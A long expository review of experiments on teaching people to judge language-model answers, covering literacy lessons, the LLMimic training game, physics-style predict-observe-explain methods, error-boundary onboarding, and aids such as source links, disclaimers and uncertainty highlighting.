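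The text gives two results that would be hard to explain if a language model were a database, which should make readers less likely to blend the new information with the old belief. The sentences about web search should help readers keep believing the text when they see an assistant search. The last sentence tells readers how to use what they have learned.

The trials give some reason to expect that this text would reduce agreement with the statement "ChatGPT looks up its answers", but they give little evidence about whether its readers would find more errors. The studies that Danielson and colleagues pooled appeared between 1986 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and tested beliefs about science.

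To measure this text's effect on oversight, researchers could have one group read it and another group read a text of the same length without the refutation. A few days later, both groups would accept or reject a set of answers, some with wrong dates or invented books.

### A short lesson on ChatGPT for Estonian students

Experiments with other kinds of AI had given researchers some reason for optimism. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which Chiang and Yin gave people a short text warning that an AI performs worse on data unlike its training data. The text significantly reduced over-reliance. In a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

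Puppart and Aru tried a similar lesson about ChatGPT with 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. All of them read a short introduction that described ChatGPT's strengths. A randomly chosen group also read a lesson explaining that ChatGPT predicts the next word, how to write good prompts, and what kinds of mistakes it makes, with screenshots of real errors. This group read for an average of 4.3 minutes, and the others for 0.9 minutes.

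The students then saw eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and decided whether to use its answer. Half of the answers were wrong. In the table, *d′* and *c* come from each group's average acceptance rates.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only (17 students) | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| Introduction and lesson (19 students) | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.37 | −0.15 |

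The lesson nearly doubled under-reliance, from 19.1% to 36.8% of ChatGPT's right answers (*p* = .025). Over-reliance fell, but the drop was not statistically significant. Students who had the lesson made the right choice about ChatGPT's answer 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the others.

The sample is far too small to show that the lesson halved the students' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The difference in *d′* is only about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson made students distrust ChatGPT in general, because then the students should also have accepted fewer wrong answers. They did accept fewer, by 7 percentage points. If *d′* had stayed at 0.73 and only the criterion had moved to −0.15, the students would have accepted about 70% of right answers and 42% of wrong ones. With so few students, the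 actual results are compatible with those rates.

Two features of the study may also have exaggerated the rise in under-reliance. Puppart and Aru excluded five students who read the lesson in less than 30 seconds. If this rule removed careless students only from the group that had the lesson, the other group may have contained more students who accepted answers without thinking. Also, when students declined ChatGPT's answer, the survey removed that answer from the options. A student who wanted to solve a puzzle independently, and would have reached the same answer as ChatGPT, therefore counted as under-relying.

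The lesson's content helps explain why students did not get better at spotting errors. It included a warning that ChatGPT can fail at mathematical and logical reasoning, but all eight test questions were mathematical or logical puzzles. The warning therefore applied equally to every answer and could not help students decide which ones to suspect. Chiang and Yin's text, by contrast, described a particular situation in which the AI was less reliable.

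Some of the lesson's advice was also hard to use in the test. The lesson recommended asking ChatGPT the same question several times, but students saw only a screenshot of one answer. They had to find the mistake by following the reasoning, and many did not, even when it was obvious. In one puzzle about weighing objects, 19 of the 36 students accepted ChatGPT's answer although its calculation gave one object a weight of −200 grams.

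The lesson mostly explained how ChatGPT works and listed its weaknesses, without stating what the students might wrongly believe, so it wasn't mainly a refutation text either. It came closest when it told students not to assume, after several correct answers, that the next one would be correct too. Its failure is therefore weak evidence against refuting specific misconceptions.

The lesson looks more successful when judged by the students' own reports. Those who read it were significantly more likely than the others to say that they now knew more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but not about its limitations, although much of the lesson covered them. Puppart and Aru suggest that the students may already have known about the limitations. Students who read the lesson spent no longer on their decisions than the others, at about a minute and a half per puzzle.

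### Which health questions to ask

A lesson can also aim to change what people delegate to an assistant, so that they have fewer risky answers to judge. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested this with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. One group watched an animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, another saw the same content as images, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT questions in several scenarios.

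For higher-risk scenarios, the average intention was 3.12 out of 5 in the control group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. For lower-risk scenarios, the groups did not differ. Participants had therefore become more cautious about ChatGPT only where a wrong answer could do more harm, as a sensible overseer would.

This result is more encouraging than the Estonian one and comes from a much larger trial, but it concerns only intentions. People who have just watched an animation about the risks of asking ChatGPT health questions can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for, and they may still ask ChatGPT such questions at home. If they do ask less, those who call a doctor instead are probably better off, but those who do nothing may lose useful advice. The trial also does not show whether people who still ask judge the answers any better.

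### Playing the part of a model in training

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which the player goes through a language model's training instead of only reading about it. In the first stage, the player picks the next token from several candidates and sees the loss (a measure of error) rise after a bad choice and fall after a good one. Next, the player learns to answer questions by imitating examples. In the last stage, the player chooses between two acceptable answers and earns a reward for picking the one people prefer. Short notes along the way explain ideas such as hallucination.

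Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 274 American adults to play the game or watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to one of three AI agents that tried to persuade them. One agent asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Another, based on a test that OpenAI uses to study manipulation, tried to get money for no particular cause. The third helped people book a hotel in New York and promoted certain hotels by marking them as "featured". The money was not real, but the researchers asked participants to act as if it were.

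| What the agent wanted | Persuaded after the history video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| A donation to a children's charity | 76% (41 of 54) | 69% (36 of 52) |
| Money for no particular cause | 32% (11 of 34) | 26% (11 of 42) |
| Choosing a promoted hotel | 60% (27 of 45) | 45% (21 of 47) |
| All three | 59% (79 of 133) | 48% (68 of 141) |

After adjusting for the scenario and for participants' backgrounds, Fan and colleagues found that the game led to 42% lower odds of being persuaded (*p* = .045). This looks larger than the difference in the table because it is a relative change in odds, not a difference in percentage points. The estimate is also uncertain in a study of this size, with a 95% confidence interval from a 1% to a 66% reduction. Without the adjustment, the difference of 11 percentage points narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* ≈ .06), and none of the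 three scenarios shows a significant effect by itself.

If the effect is real, it looks more like general resistance than better judgement, because the players gave less often to the charity as well as to the agent with no cause. If we count accepting the charity's request and refusing the other one as correct, the percentages imply a *d′* of 1.16 after the video and 1.14 after the game. The players therefore distinguished the two requests no better and were only less ready to agree (the criterion was −0.12 after the video and 0.07 after the game). This comparison is rough, because different people faced each request and refusing to donate to a charity is not an error.

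Fan and colleagues acknowledge the general resistance but also see signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity than the video group did ($72 on average, compared with $63) and less to the agent with no cause ($43 compared with $61). However, with only 11 people in each group for the second comparison, that gap could easily be due to chance.

It is also unclear which part of the game had an effect. LLMimic explains how models learn, but it also has players write persuasive messages about losing weight and shows them how models use emotional appeals and personal details. That practice may help players recognise persuasion a few minutes later, even if they understand nothing about tokens. Researchers could test this by comparing the full game with a version that leaves out persuasion, and with a lesson on persuasion that leaves out the training of models.

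The questionnaire results do not support the explanation that players resisted because they understood AI better. Players rated their own AI literacy higher than the video group did (55.2 compared with 51.4 out of 70), but people with higher ratings were not significantly harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups and did not predict persuasion either.

These ratings are an especially poor guide to what the game taught. Players agreed more strongly than the video group that they could choose suitable tools for programming an AI, although picking tokens and answers in a game involves no programming. They weren't significantly more likely than the video group to report noticing when AI influences their decisions, even though the experiment measured influence. The game may have made people feel more knowledgeable in general, as using a music recommender for five days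 did in the AuPair experiment.

### Machines, tools or companions

Lessons also differ in what they compare a model to. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos, each under five minutes long, for *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. All three explained that models learn from data. One then described how a model produces text, another described tasks it is suited to, and the third presented it as a possible social companion. In November 2024, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none, then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

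People who watched the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models than the other groups did. On a seven-point scale, their average rating was 5.0 for cognitive capacities such as reasoning, compared with 4.5 in the other groups, and 2.2 for emotional capacities, compared with 1.6. The machine and tool videos did not lower these ratings.

The videos also made people more confident in their ratings of the models (5.0, compared with 4.5 among those who watched none), although the two groups' average ratings were about the same. People who watched the machine or tool video also felt more able to get a model to do what they wanted, but the first study did not test whether they actually were more able.

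Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response to each from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. The researchers made right and wrong responses equally likely to contain a contradiction. One response, for instance, said that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is completely banned.

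The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacities to language models, but it had no detectable effect on how much they relied on Theta. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 77% of the time after the companion video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 76% after no video. Colombatto and colleagues found that people who consider ChatGPT more intelligent take its advice more often. If that correlation were causal, the half-point rise in cognitive ratings would increase agreement by less than 3 percentage points, too little for this experiment to detect reliably. Changing how people think of a model's mind may therefore affect their reliance slightly, but there is no sign of a large effect.

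The machine video did change how people responded to contradictions. Across all groups, participants agreed with 85% of Theta's consistent responses and 62% of its inconsistent ones. After the machine video, the figures were 87% and 57%. Participants' ability to tell the two kinds of response apart, measured by *d′*, was 0.96 after the machine video, compared with 0.73 across all groups. The researchers had planned the analysis in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely, but they still recommend confirming the result with more natural messages.

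Getting better at noticing contradictions could not help people choose the right answers in this experiment, because Theta's inconsistent responses were right as often as its consistent ones. Participants also could not tell which answers were right. They agreed with 80% of the wrong answers and 71% of the right ones, perhaps because the wrong answers matched what they already believed. In ordinary use, a response that contradicts itself is probably wrong more often than one that doesn't, so noticing contradictions should help.

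The machine video is also the only one of these lessons that seems to have made people more selective about the text in front of them. This may be because, when a model contradicts itself, people who picture it as a person assume it has a consistent view and expressed it badly, while people who picture it as a machine see no reason to excuse the contradiction. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. Contradictions are still useful for a lesson to point out, because users can notice them without knowing the subject and then know which sentence to check.

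## Practice with prediction, checking and feedback

Most of the lessons described so far tell people about language models and leave them to apply the information later. Teachers can instead have learners predict what will happen in a particular case, observe the result, and explain any difference. Physics teachers have used this cycle for decades. Researchers have recently adapted parts of it to teach people how to question a chatbot and recognise where an AI is likely to fail.

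### Predict, observe, explain

In the predict-observe-explain method, learners predict the outcome of an event and justify their prediction, describe what they see, and then try to explain it (Keogh, Dabell and Naylor, *Predict-observe-explain*). Joyce (2006), in *Predict, Observe, Explain (POE)*, credits the method to White and Gunstone, who published it in 1992.

A teacher could use the cycle to address the belief that chatbots look up their answers. She tells the class that she will open five separate chats with an assistant that has no search tool and ask in each one when a little-known local bridge opened. The students write down what they expect to happen and why. Those who think the assistant looks up answers in a database predict the same year each time. If it gives three different years, they have to explain why. Their written reasons also show the teacher which belief led to the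 prediction.

Asking learners to predict a result may also help them see it correctly. *Role of physics lecture demonstrations in conceptual learning* (Miller, Lasry and colleagues, 2013) compared what students reported seeing in physics demonstrations with what had happened. About one report in five was wrong. Students who had predicted the outcome were roughly 20% more likely to observe it correctly, even if their prediction was wrong.

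In *Classroom demonstrations*, Crouch, Fagen and colleagues (2004) tested how much prediction adds to a demonstration. They used seven demonstrations over a semester in a physics course whose 133 students met in small sections. Each week some sections only watched, some predicted the outcome first, some predicted it and also discussed the result with classmates, and some did not see the demonstration. The sections rotated through these four conditions, so every student experienced each one about equally often. At the end of the semester, students predicted and explained the outcomes of the same seven situations.

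| What students had done | Correct outcome | Correct explanation | Class time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not seen the demonstration | 61% | 22% | None |
| Watched it | 70% | 24% | 11 minutes |
| Predicted, then watched | 77% | 30% | 13 minutes |
| Predicted, watched and discussed | 82% | 32% | 21 minutes |

Students who only watched the demonstration could explain the physics hardly any better than students who had not seen it. Students who predicted the outcome first did significantly better than those who had not seen it, and predicting took two extra minutes of class time. The advantage of predicting over only watching is less certain, because the gap of 6 percentage points in explanations could easily arise by chance (*p* is about 0.2). A teacher who shows an invented citation on screen and explains it is giving a watch-only demonstration, the kind that taught these students least.

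### Normalised gain and peer instruction

Physics teachers have also compared whole courses. Because classes start with different amounts of knowledge, they often use the normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that a class achieves:

$$g = \frac{\text{final score} - \text{initial score}}{100 - \text{initial score}}$$

At Harvard in 1991, for example, one class's average on the Force Concept Inventory rose from 71% to 85%. The class gained 14 of a possible 29 percentage points, so *g* was about 0.48. A class that rose from 40% to 54% would also gain 14 points, but its *g* would be only 0.23.

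*Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (Hake, 1998) collected results from 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students. In 48 of the courses, students did activities that gave them immediate feedback through discussion with classmates or teachers. These courses had an average gain of 0.48, compared with 0.23 for the 14 courses that relied mainly on lectures, set laboratory exercises and standard exam problems. None of the 62 courses reached 0.7, and seven of the interactive ones fell below 0.3.

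Hake asked for results in talks and emails, and teachers with good results were more likely to send them, as he acknowledges in *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*. His data can therefore show that interactive courses can do much better than lectures, which was his question, but not how much better they do on average. The gap also appeared within the five institutions where he could compare both kinds of course, with the interactive ones scoring 0.23 to 0.33 higher.

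Later data agree with Hake's. *Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics* (Von Korff, Archibeque and colleagues, 2016) reviewed about 600 classes with some 45,000 students and again found significantly higher gains with interactive teaching. However, gains varied widely within each method, and researchers may have left poor results unpublished. *Dominant misconceptions and alluvial flows between Engineering and Physical Science students* (2024) cites a recent average gain of 22% for traditional lectures, almost the same as Hake's.

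Normalised gain can mislead when researchers calculate it for each student and average the results. A student who falls from 90% to 80% has a gain of −1, and one who rises from 40% to 70% has a gain of 0.5. Their average gain is −0.25, even though their average score rose by 10 points. In *Introduction of interactive learning into French university physics classrooms* (2013), the average gain was more than twice as high in the interactive classes as in the traditional ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference was statistically significant in another comparison of interactive and traditional classes in the same study.

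Peer instruction is the best-known interactive method. Crouch and Mazur (2001), in *Peer Instruction*, describe how it works in a Harvard lecture. After briefly presenting a concept, the lecturer asks a question about it, and students have a minute or two to answer alone. They then spend two to four minutes trying to convince their neighbours, and answer again before the lecturer explains the solution.

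Nearly half of the correct answers in one semester came only after the discussion, and students switched from a right answer to a wrong one 6% of the time. Most students seem to have understood the ideas, though some may have copied a confident neighbour. When Crouch and Mazur tested the same ideas in new situations at the end of another course, about as many students succeeded as had answered correctly after discussion.

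The Harvard course's gain rose from 0.25 under traditional teaching in 1990 to 0.49 in the first year of peer instruction and 0.74 in 1997. The later rise cannot be attributed entirely to peer instruction, because the teachers also introduced a new textbook, new reading assignments and group work outside lectures. Similarly, Hake's comparison cannot show how much prediction or feedback contributed, because all 48 interactive courses used discussion between students and most also used computer-based laboratories.

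David Sokoloff and Ronald Thornton's interactive lecture demonstrations are built around prediction. According to Arizona State University's *Interactive Lecture Demonstrations*, the instructor first performs the experiment without showing the measurements, and students write down individual, ungraded predictions before discussing them in small groups. Thornton reports normalised gains of 30–90%, according to SERC's *Why Use Interactive Lecture Demonstrations*. The wide range suggests that the gains depend heavily on the class or the teacher.

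All this research measured whether students understood a fixed set of laws, usually after weeks or months of teaching. A demonstration with a language model is also less predictable than one with a falling ball, because the model samples its answers. The assistant might give the same year for the bridge five times and seem to confirm the belief that the teacher wanted to correct. She should try the question many times beforehand and show the class enough answers to reveal how much they vary.

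### A two-hour workshop in a French school

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a workshop that combined explanation with practice. Students aged 13 to 15 learned how language models generate text and why fluent answers can be wrong or incomplete. They discussed common problems in models' answers, then worked in small groups. Each group received a goal and a first prompt, and predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer. The group then tried the prompt, judged the result, and revised the prompt or continued the conversation if necessary.

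Two days later, students had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot. Students who had not attended the workshop did the same problems. The problems were on paper, so students could not paste them into the chatbot. Each came with a suggested prompt, which students could use or replace. Half of the prompts were underspecified, meaning they left out information the chatbot needed, but nobody told the students this. For a problem about a candle under a glass, for instance, the prompt might ask only why candles go out. After reading the chatbot's response, students judged whether it was correct, asked a follow-up question if they wanted to, and wrote an answer in their own words.

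| | Workshop (76 students) | No workshop (40 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted underspecified prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted well-specified prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up after accepting an underspecified prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.38 | 10.29 |

The workshop group accepted significantly fewer underspecified prompts (*p* = .022) and asked follow-up questions about twice as often. The evidence that they became better at telling good prompts from bad ones is weaker. Their average *d′* for prompts was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .15). Each student saw only three prompts of each kind, so these estimates are imprecise. The workshop group may have accepted fewer underspecified prompts partly because they were more reluctant to use suggested prompts in general.

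Students' judgements of the chatbot's responses are stronger evidence of better discrimination. When they had accepted the suggested prompt, students in both groups were more likely to call the response correct if the prompt was well specified. This difference was significantly larger in the workshop group (*p* = .012), by an amount equivalent to a rise in *d′* of roughly 0.5. However, Clerc and colleagues did not collect the students' conversations, so they could not check each response. They relied on separate tests, in which the underspecified prompts had usually produced poor responses and the well-specified prompts good ones.

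The workshop also seems to have changed how rejecting a good prompt affected students' scores. Students without the workshop scored about 4.3 points out of 20 lower when they replaced a well-specified prompt than when they used it, while workshop students scored 1.6 points higher. Rejecting useful help therefore lowered students' scores only when they could not come up with something as good themselves. This comparison includes only students who accepted some well-specified prompts and rejected others, so it rests on a small part of the sample.

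The improvement in final scores was modest. A randomly chosen workshop student would score higher than a randomly chosen student from the other group about 62% of the time. Clerc and colleagues' rank-based test gives *p* = .04, but an ordinary comparison of the averages gives about .10.

Questionnaires would not have shown these differences. Before the problems, students rated their knowledge of chatbots, their trust in them and their habits of monitoring their own thinking. None of these ratings reliably predicted how they used the chatbot, and their correlations with final scores were 0.01 and 0.04. The workshop hardly changed students' ratings of their attitudes to chatbots. In Puppart and Aru's Estonian trial, by contrast, students who read a lesson said they knew more but were no better at judging ChatGPT's answers.

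The workshop may not have caused all of these differences, because the school timetable determined which classes attended. One class may have had stronger science students or a better teacher, and Clerc and colleagues did not measure science ability beforehand. The groups rated chatbots similarly before the study, but those ratings predicted nothing, so they are little evidence that the groups were comparable. The analysis also treated students as independent of their classmates, which probably made the results look more certain than they were.

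Of the 162 students who started, Clerc and colleagues excluded 27 who attended the workshop but missed the test, and 19 who did not finish all six problems. The first exclusion could affect only the workshop group. If the students who missed the test were less motivated than their classmates, excluding them raised that group's results.

The students mostly used GPT-4o mini, and some used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-nano or GPT-3.5, all of which are old models. A current assistant may guess the missing information or ask for it, which would make accepting an underspecified prompt less harmful. The workshop also trained students for only one kind of failure, where an underspecified prompt gets an inadequate answer. It did not cover checking facts against other sources, which users need to do when a complete prompt gets a false answer.

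Despite these limits, the study measured what students did with a chatbot two days later, which the studies of text-only lessons did not. The workshop students had practised almost the same routine on different subjects. The other group had no lesson, so the study can't separate the effect of the practice from that of the explanation.

### Teaching where an AI fails, through examples

Clerc's students learned a general routine. Other researchers have tried to teach people where a particular AI fails (its error boundary), a process they call onboarding.

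In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) gave people questions about Wikipedia passages. People could answer each question themselves or leave it to an AI. An algorithm chose nine teaching examples that together should show where to trust the AI. For each example, people answered the question and then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They also saw two related examples that showed how far the lesson applied, and wrote a rule, such as "the AI is good at questions about musicians".

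Only 25 of the 50 learners wrote the right rules, while others wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or irrelevant. On 15 new questions, learners with the right rules scored 63 out of 100, and the others scored 54. This suggests that the rules helped, but people who can work out a rule may also be better at answering questions. All the learners together scored 58, the same as an untrained group, although the untrained group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

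This experiment used a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. The researchers simulated it because the errors of the real system they had first studied, one of the best for the task, fell into only a few small groups, which made it hard to test whether people had learned anything.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used real AI systems and gave people the rules instead of asking them to write their own. In one task, people decided whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. In each lesson, they made a decision, learned whether they and the AI were right, and read a description of similar images along with the AI's accuracy on them. They repeated any lesson they got wrong.

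People with this training were 82.6% accurate when working with the AI, compared with 77.2% for people without it (*p* = .042 after correction for multiple comparisons). People alone and the AI alone each scored about 79%. Another group practised with feedback but without the descriptions, and a different algorithm chose their examples. Their accuracy was 80.4%, which was not significantly higher than the untrained group's and was too close to 82.6% to show that the descriptions helped.

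The same training method did not improve people's scores when they worked with a language model. People answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, and scored 74.4% with the training and 75.0% without it.

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) suspected that the measure was partly to blame. Someone who learns that a model is bad at statistics may still be unable to answer the statistics question, so knowing not to trust the model does not raise their score. They repeated the study with the same descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses, but asked 20 people to predict when the model would be wrong.

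After the training, 18 of the 20 participants predicted the model's failures better, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). This is some of the most direct evidence that people can learn a language model's error boundary. The evidence is limited because the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, they answered the same questions before and after the training, and there was no untrained group for comparison.

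The training made some predictions worse. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues found that people had applied descriptions to questions that did not clearly fit them. A description of where a model fails can therefore cause new mistakes if users cannot tell which cases it covers.

### What feedback needs

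To learn from feedback, a person needs to know which answers were right, see enough wrong ones to find a pattern, and practise on tasks like those they will do later. Bansal's assembly-line game met all three requirements, but ordinary use of a chat assistant may meet only the third.

People can learn to match their reliance on a model to its accuracy when someone tells them the right answers. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned to rely more on an accurate model than on an inaccurate one after a few questions with feedback. The paper points out that users rarely get such feedback, because they mostly ask about things they do not know. The consequences of financial or career advice may take years to appear, and some historical or political questions never get a settled answer. Knowing a model's overall accuracy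 also does not tell people which of its answers to doubt.

Supplying the right answers gets harder as models get stronger. A teacher can check a school sum in seconds, but a lawyer may need most of a day to check an assistant's review of a 40-page contract. When a strong model disagrees with the teacher's answer key, the key may be wrong. Strong models also rarely make mistakes on the tasks that are easiest to mark, so practice on those tasks may teach users little about the work they most need to check.

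Rare errors also make it hard to learn where a model fails. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, 25 randomly chosen answers have a 60% chance of containing no mistakes, and a learner would need to check about 500 answers to see ten. One or two mistakes are usually too few to reveal a pattern. The player in Bansal's game needed several mistakes to discover that colour was irrelevant.

Teachers can collect the model's rare mistakes, or plant errors as researchers often do. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) inserted plausible misinformation into the model's responses in every task. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and someone who practises on them learns what the teacher thinks a model's mistakes look like.

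A practice set full of mistakes also makes mistakes seem more common than they are. Learners have good reason to be suspicious when half the answers are wrong, but if they were as suspicious of a model that is rarely wrong, most of the answers they rejected would be right. Teachers can reduce this risk by telling learners the model's real error rate and ending with a set of answers that has the same rate.

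Realistic practice is also harder to arrange for reviewing an agent's work than for judging answers to questions. A learner can judge 20 short answers in the time it takes to review one agent's work on a spreadsheet, and the agent's mistake may involve a file it never opened. If the exercise shows only the agent's final message, learners get no practice looking for such mistakes.

### Lessons that expire

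Stringham and colleagues propose two measures of whether a pattern of failure is worth teaching:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{errors that fit the pattern}}{\text{all errors}}$$

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{errors that fit the pattern}}{\text{right answers that fit the pattern}}$$

Suppose an assistant copies 1,000 amounts from receipts and gets 20 wrong, including 10 of the 50 amounts on creased receipts. The pattern "creased receipts" has a coverage of 50% (10 of the 20 errors) and an error ratio of 0.25 (10 wrong amounts to 40 correct ones). A user who checks only those 50 amounts, 5% of the total, will see half of the errors.

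Stringham and colleagues applied these measures to models' answers to school maths problems, grouped by the skill each problem tests. They considered a skill worth teaching users about if the model got at least a third of the problems testing it wrong (an error ratio of 0.5). GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The later GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. A lesson on all of GPT-4o's weak skills would therefore be shorter, but would leave users unprepared for almost nine in ten of its errors.

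At least four of the five lessons about GPT-3.5 would also have been out of date for users of GPT-4o. Users who still follow the old lessons will rely too little on the new model. The same onboarding method can work for a new model, but somebody has to find the new errors, write new lessons and persuade users to take them. Automatic methods can help find patterns, although those Stringham and colleagues tested often described known patterns inaccurately.

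A routine like the one Clerc's students practised should last longer, because asking whether a prompt contains enough information does not depend on one model's mistakes. The study had no follow-up months later with a newer model to check whether the students still used the routine or whether it still helped.

Some users can make their own practice material. The charity treasurer can photograph last year's receipts, since their amounts are already in the audited accounts. She can write down which ones she expects the assistant to misread, then compare its spreadsheet with the accounts. With 200 receipts and a 2% error rate, she will see only about four mistakes, too few to establish where the assistant fails. But she can repeat the test when the model changes, and she will notice if it starts to misread 20.

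## Warnings, sources and other aids shown during use

Users can forget a lesson about language models, and a new model can make it out of date. A company can instead change what users see while they decide whether to accept an answer. It can add a warning, link to sources, make the assistant less chatty, or withhold the assistant's answer until users have given their own. Such an aid may work without changing what users believe about the model if it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination, *d′*). But many aids only make users more or less willing to accept every answer (the criterion, *c*).

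### Explanations, links and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions, each with an answer from a fictitious model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Chen and colleagues later used a similar test after their videos. Theta's responses included an explanation, three links, both or neither, and each participant saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Participants could open the links but had agreed not to search the web themselves. In the table, *d′* and *c* are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

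| What Theta showed | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Two of the *d′* values are negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study answered incorrectly, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. The differences between the rows are more informative than the values.

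Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept an answer, but they also made people less curious. When no links were shown, explanations reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71% to 28% when Theta was right, and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong.

Links improved discrimination. They raised *d′* by about 0.5 when there was no explanation, and barely changed the criterion. With an explanation, the gain was smaller (about 0.3), but the experiment did not establish that explanations weaken the effect of links.

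Of the 308 participants, 189 opened no links on any of the four questions that had them. When people did open a link, they accepted 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, compared with 75% and 76% when they did not. They also spent longer on the question (2.1 minutes, compared with 1.1). People chose whether to click, so the results may partly reflect differences between the people who clicked and those who didn't.

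The links in this experiment were also unusually good. They came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages even when Theta's answer was wrong. Anyone who read the pages carefully could usually find the right answer. Links to pages that do not support the claim would help less.

People may check sources more often when they have to explain themselves. Before their online experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. These participants clicked on sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. Someone who supervises a colleague's use of AI might get a similar effect by asking which page supports a figure.

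Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions arose naturally and in only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the gap. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment could not show whether contradictions would also lead people to reject right answers.

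Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, but this would not help with a wrong answer that contains none.

### Warnings that the AI may be wrong

The simplest aid is a sentence telling users to check the model's answers. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared such a disclaimer with two more elaborate aids. Their 400 American participants answered two logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again.

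One group saw the advice alone. A second saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it. A third saw it with uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer. The table shows how often people switched to the advised answer on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer.

| Aid | Right advice taken | Wrong advice taken | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
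| None | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

The disclaimer looks like the best aid, though the evidence is weak. It was the only one that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice taken (*p* = .04), but this was one of 36 comparisons with the plain advice across the two tasks, and each group gave only about 170 relevant answers. A direct test of the rise in *d′* gives a *p* of roughly .1.

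The improvement also disappeared in the jar task. Without an aid, people moved more than halfway towards the advice 80% of the time when it was better than their own guess, and 61% of the time when it was not. With the disclaimer, they did so 74% and 53% of the time. Those rates give almost the same *d′* (0.56 and 0.57), so on this task the disclaimer seems only to have made people more reluctant to follow advice.

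Highlighting had mostly the same effect on the logic questions. The software shaded words red if the model had given them a low probability (below about 37% for the darker shade and 61% for the lighter one). A word can get a low probability because the model had no firm basis for a fact or because several wordings would have done equally well. Readers therefore saw marks on harmless phrases as well as on doubtful claims. They rated the advice less accurate and less helpful than did people who saw it without highlights.

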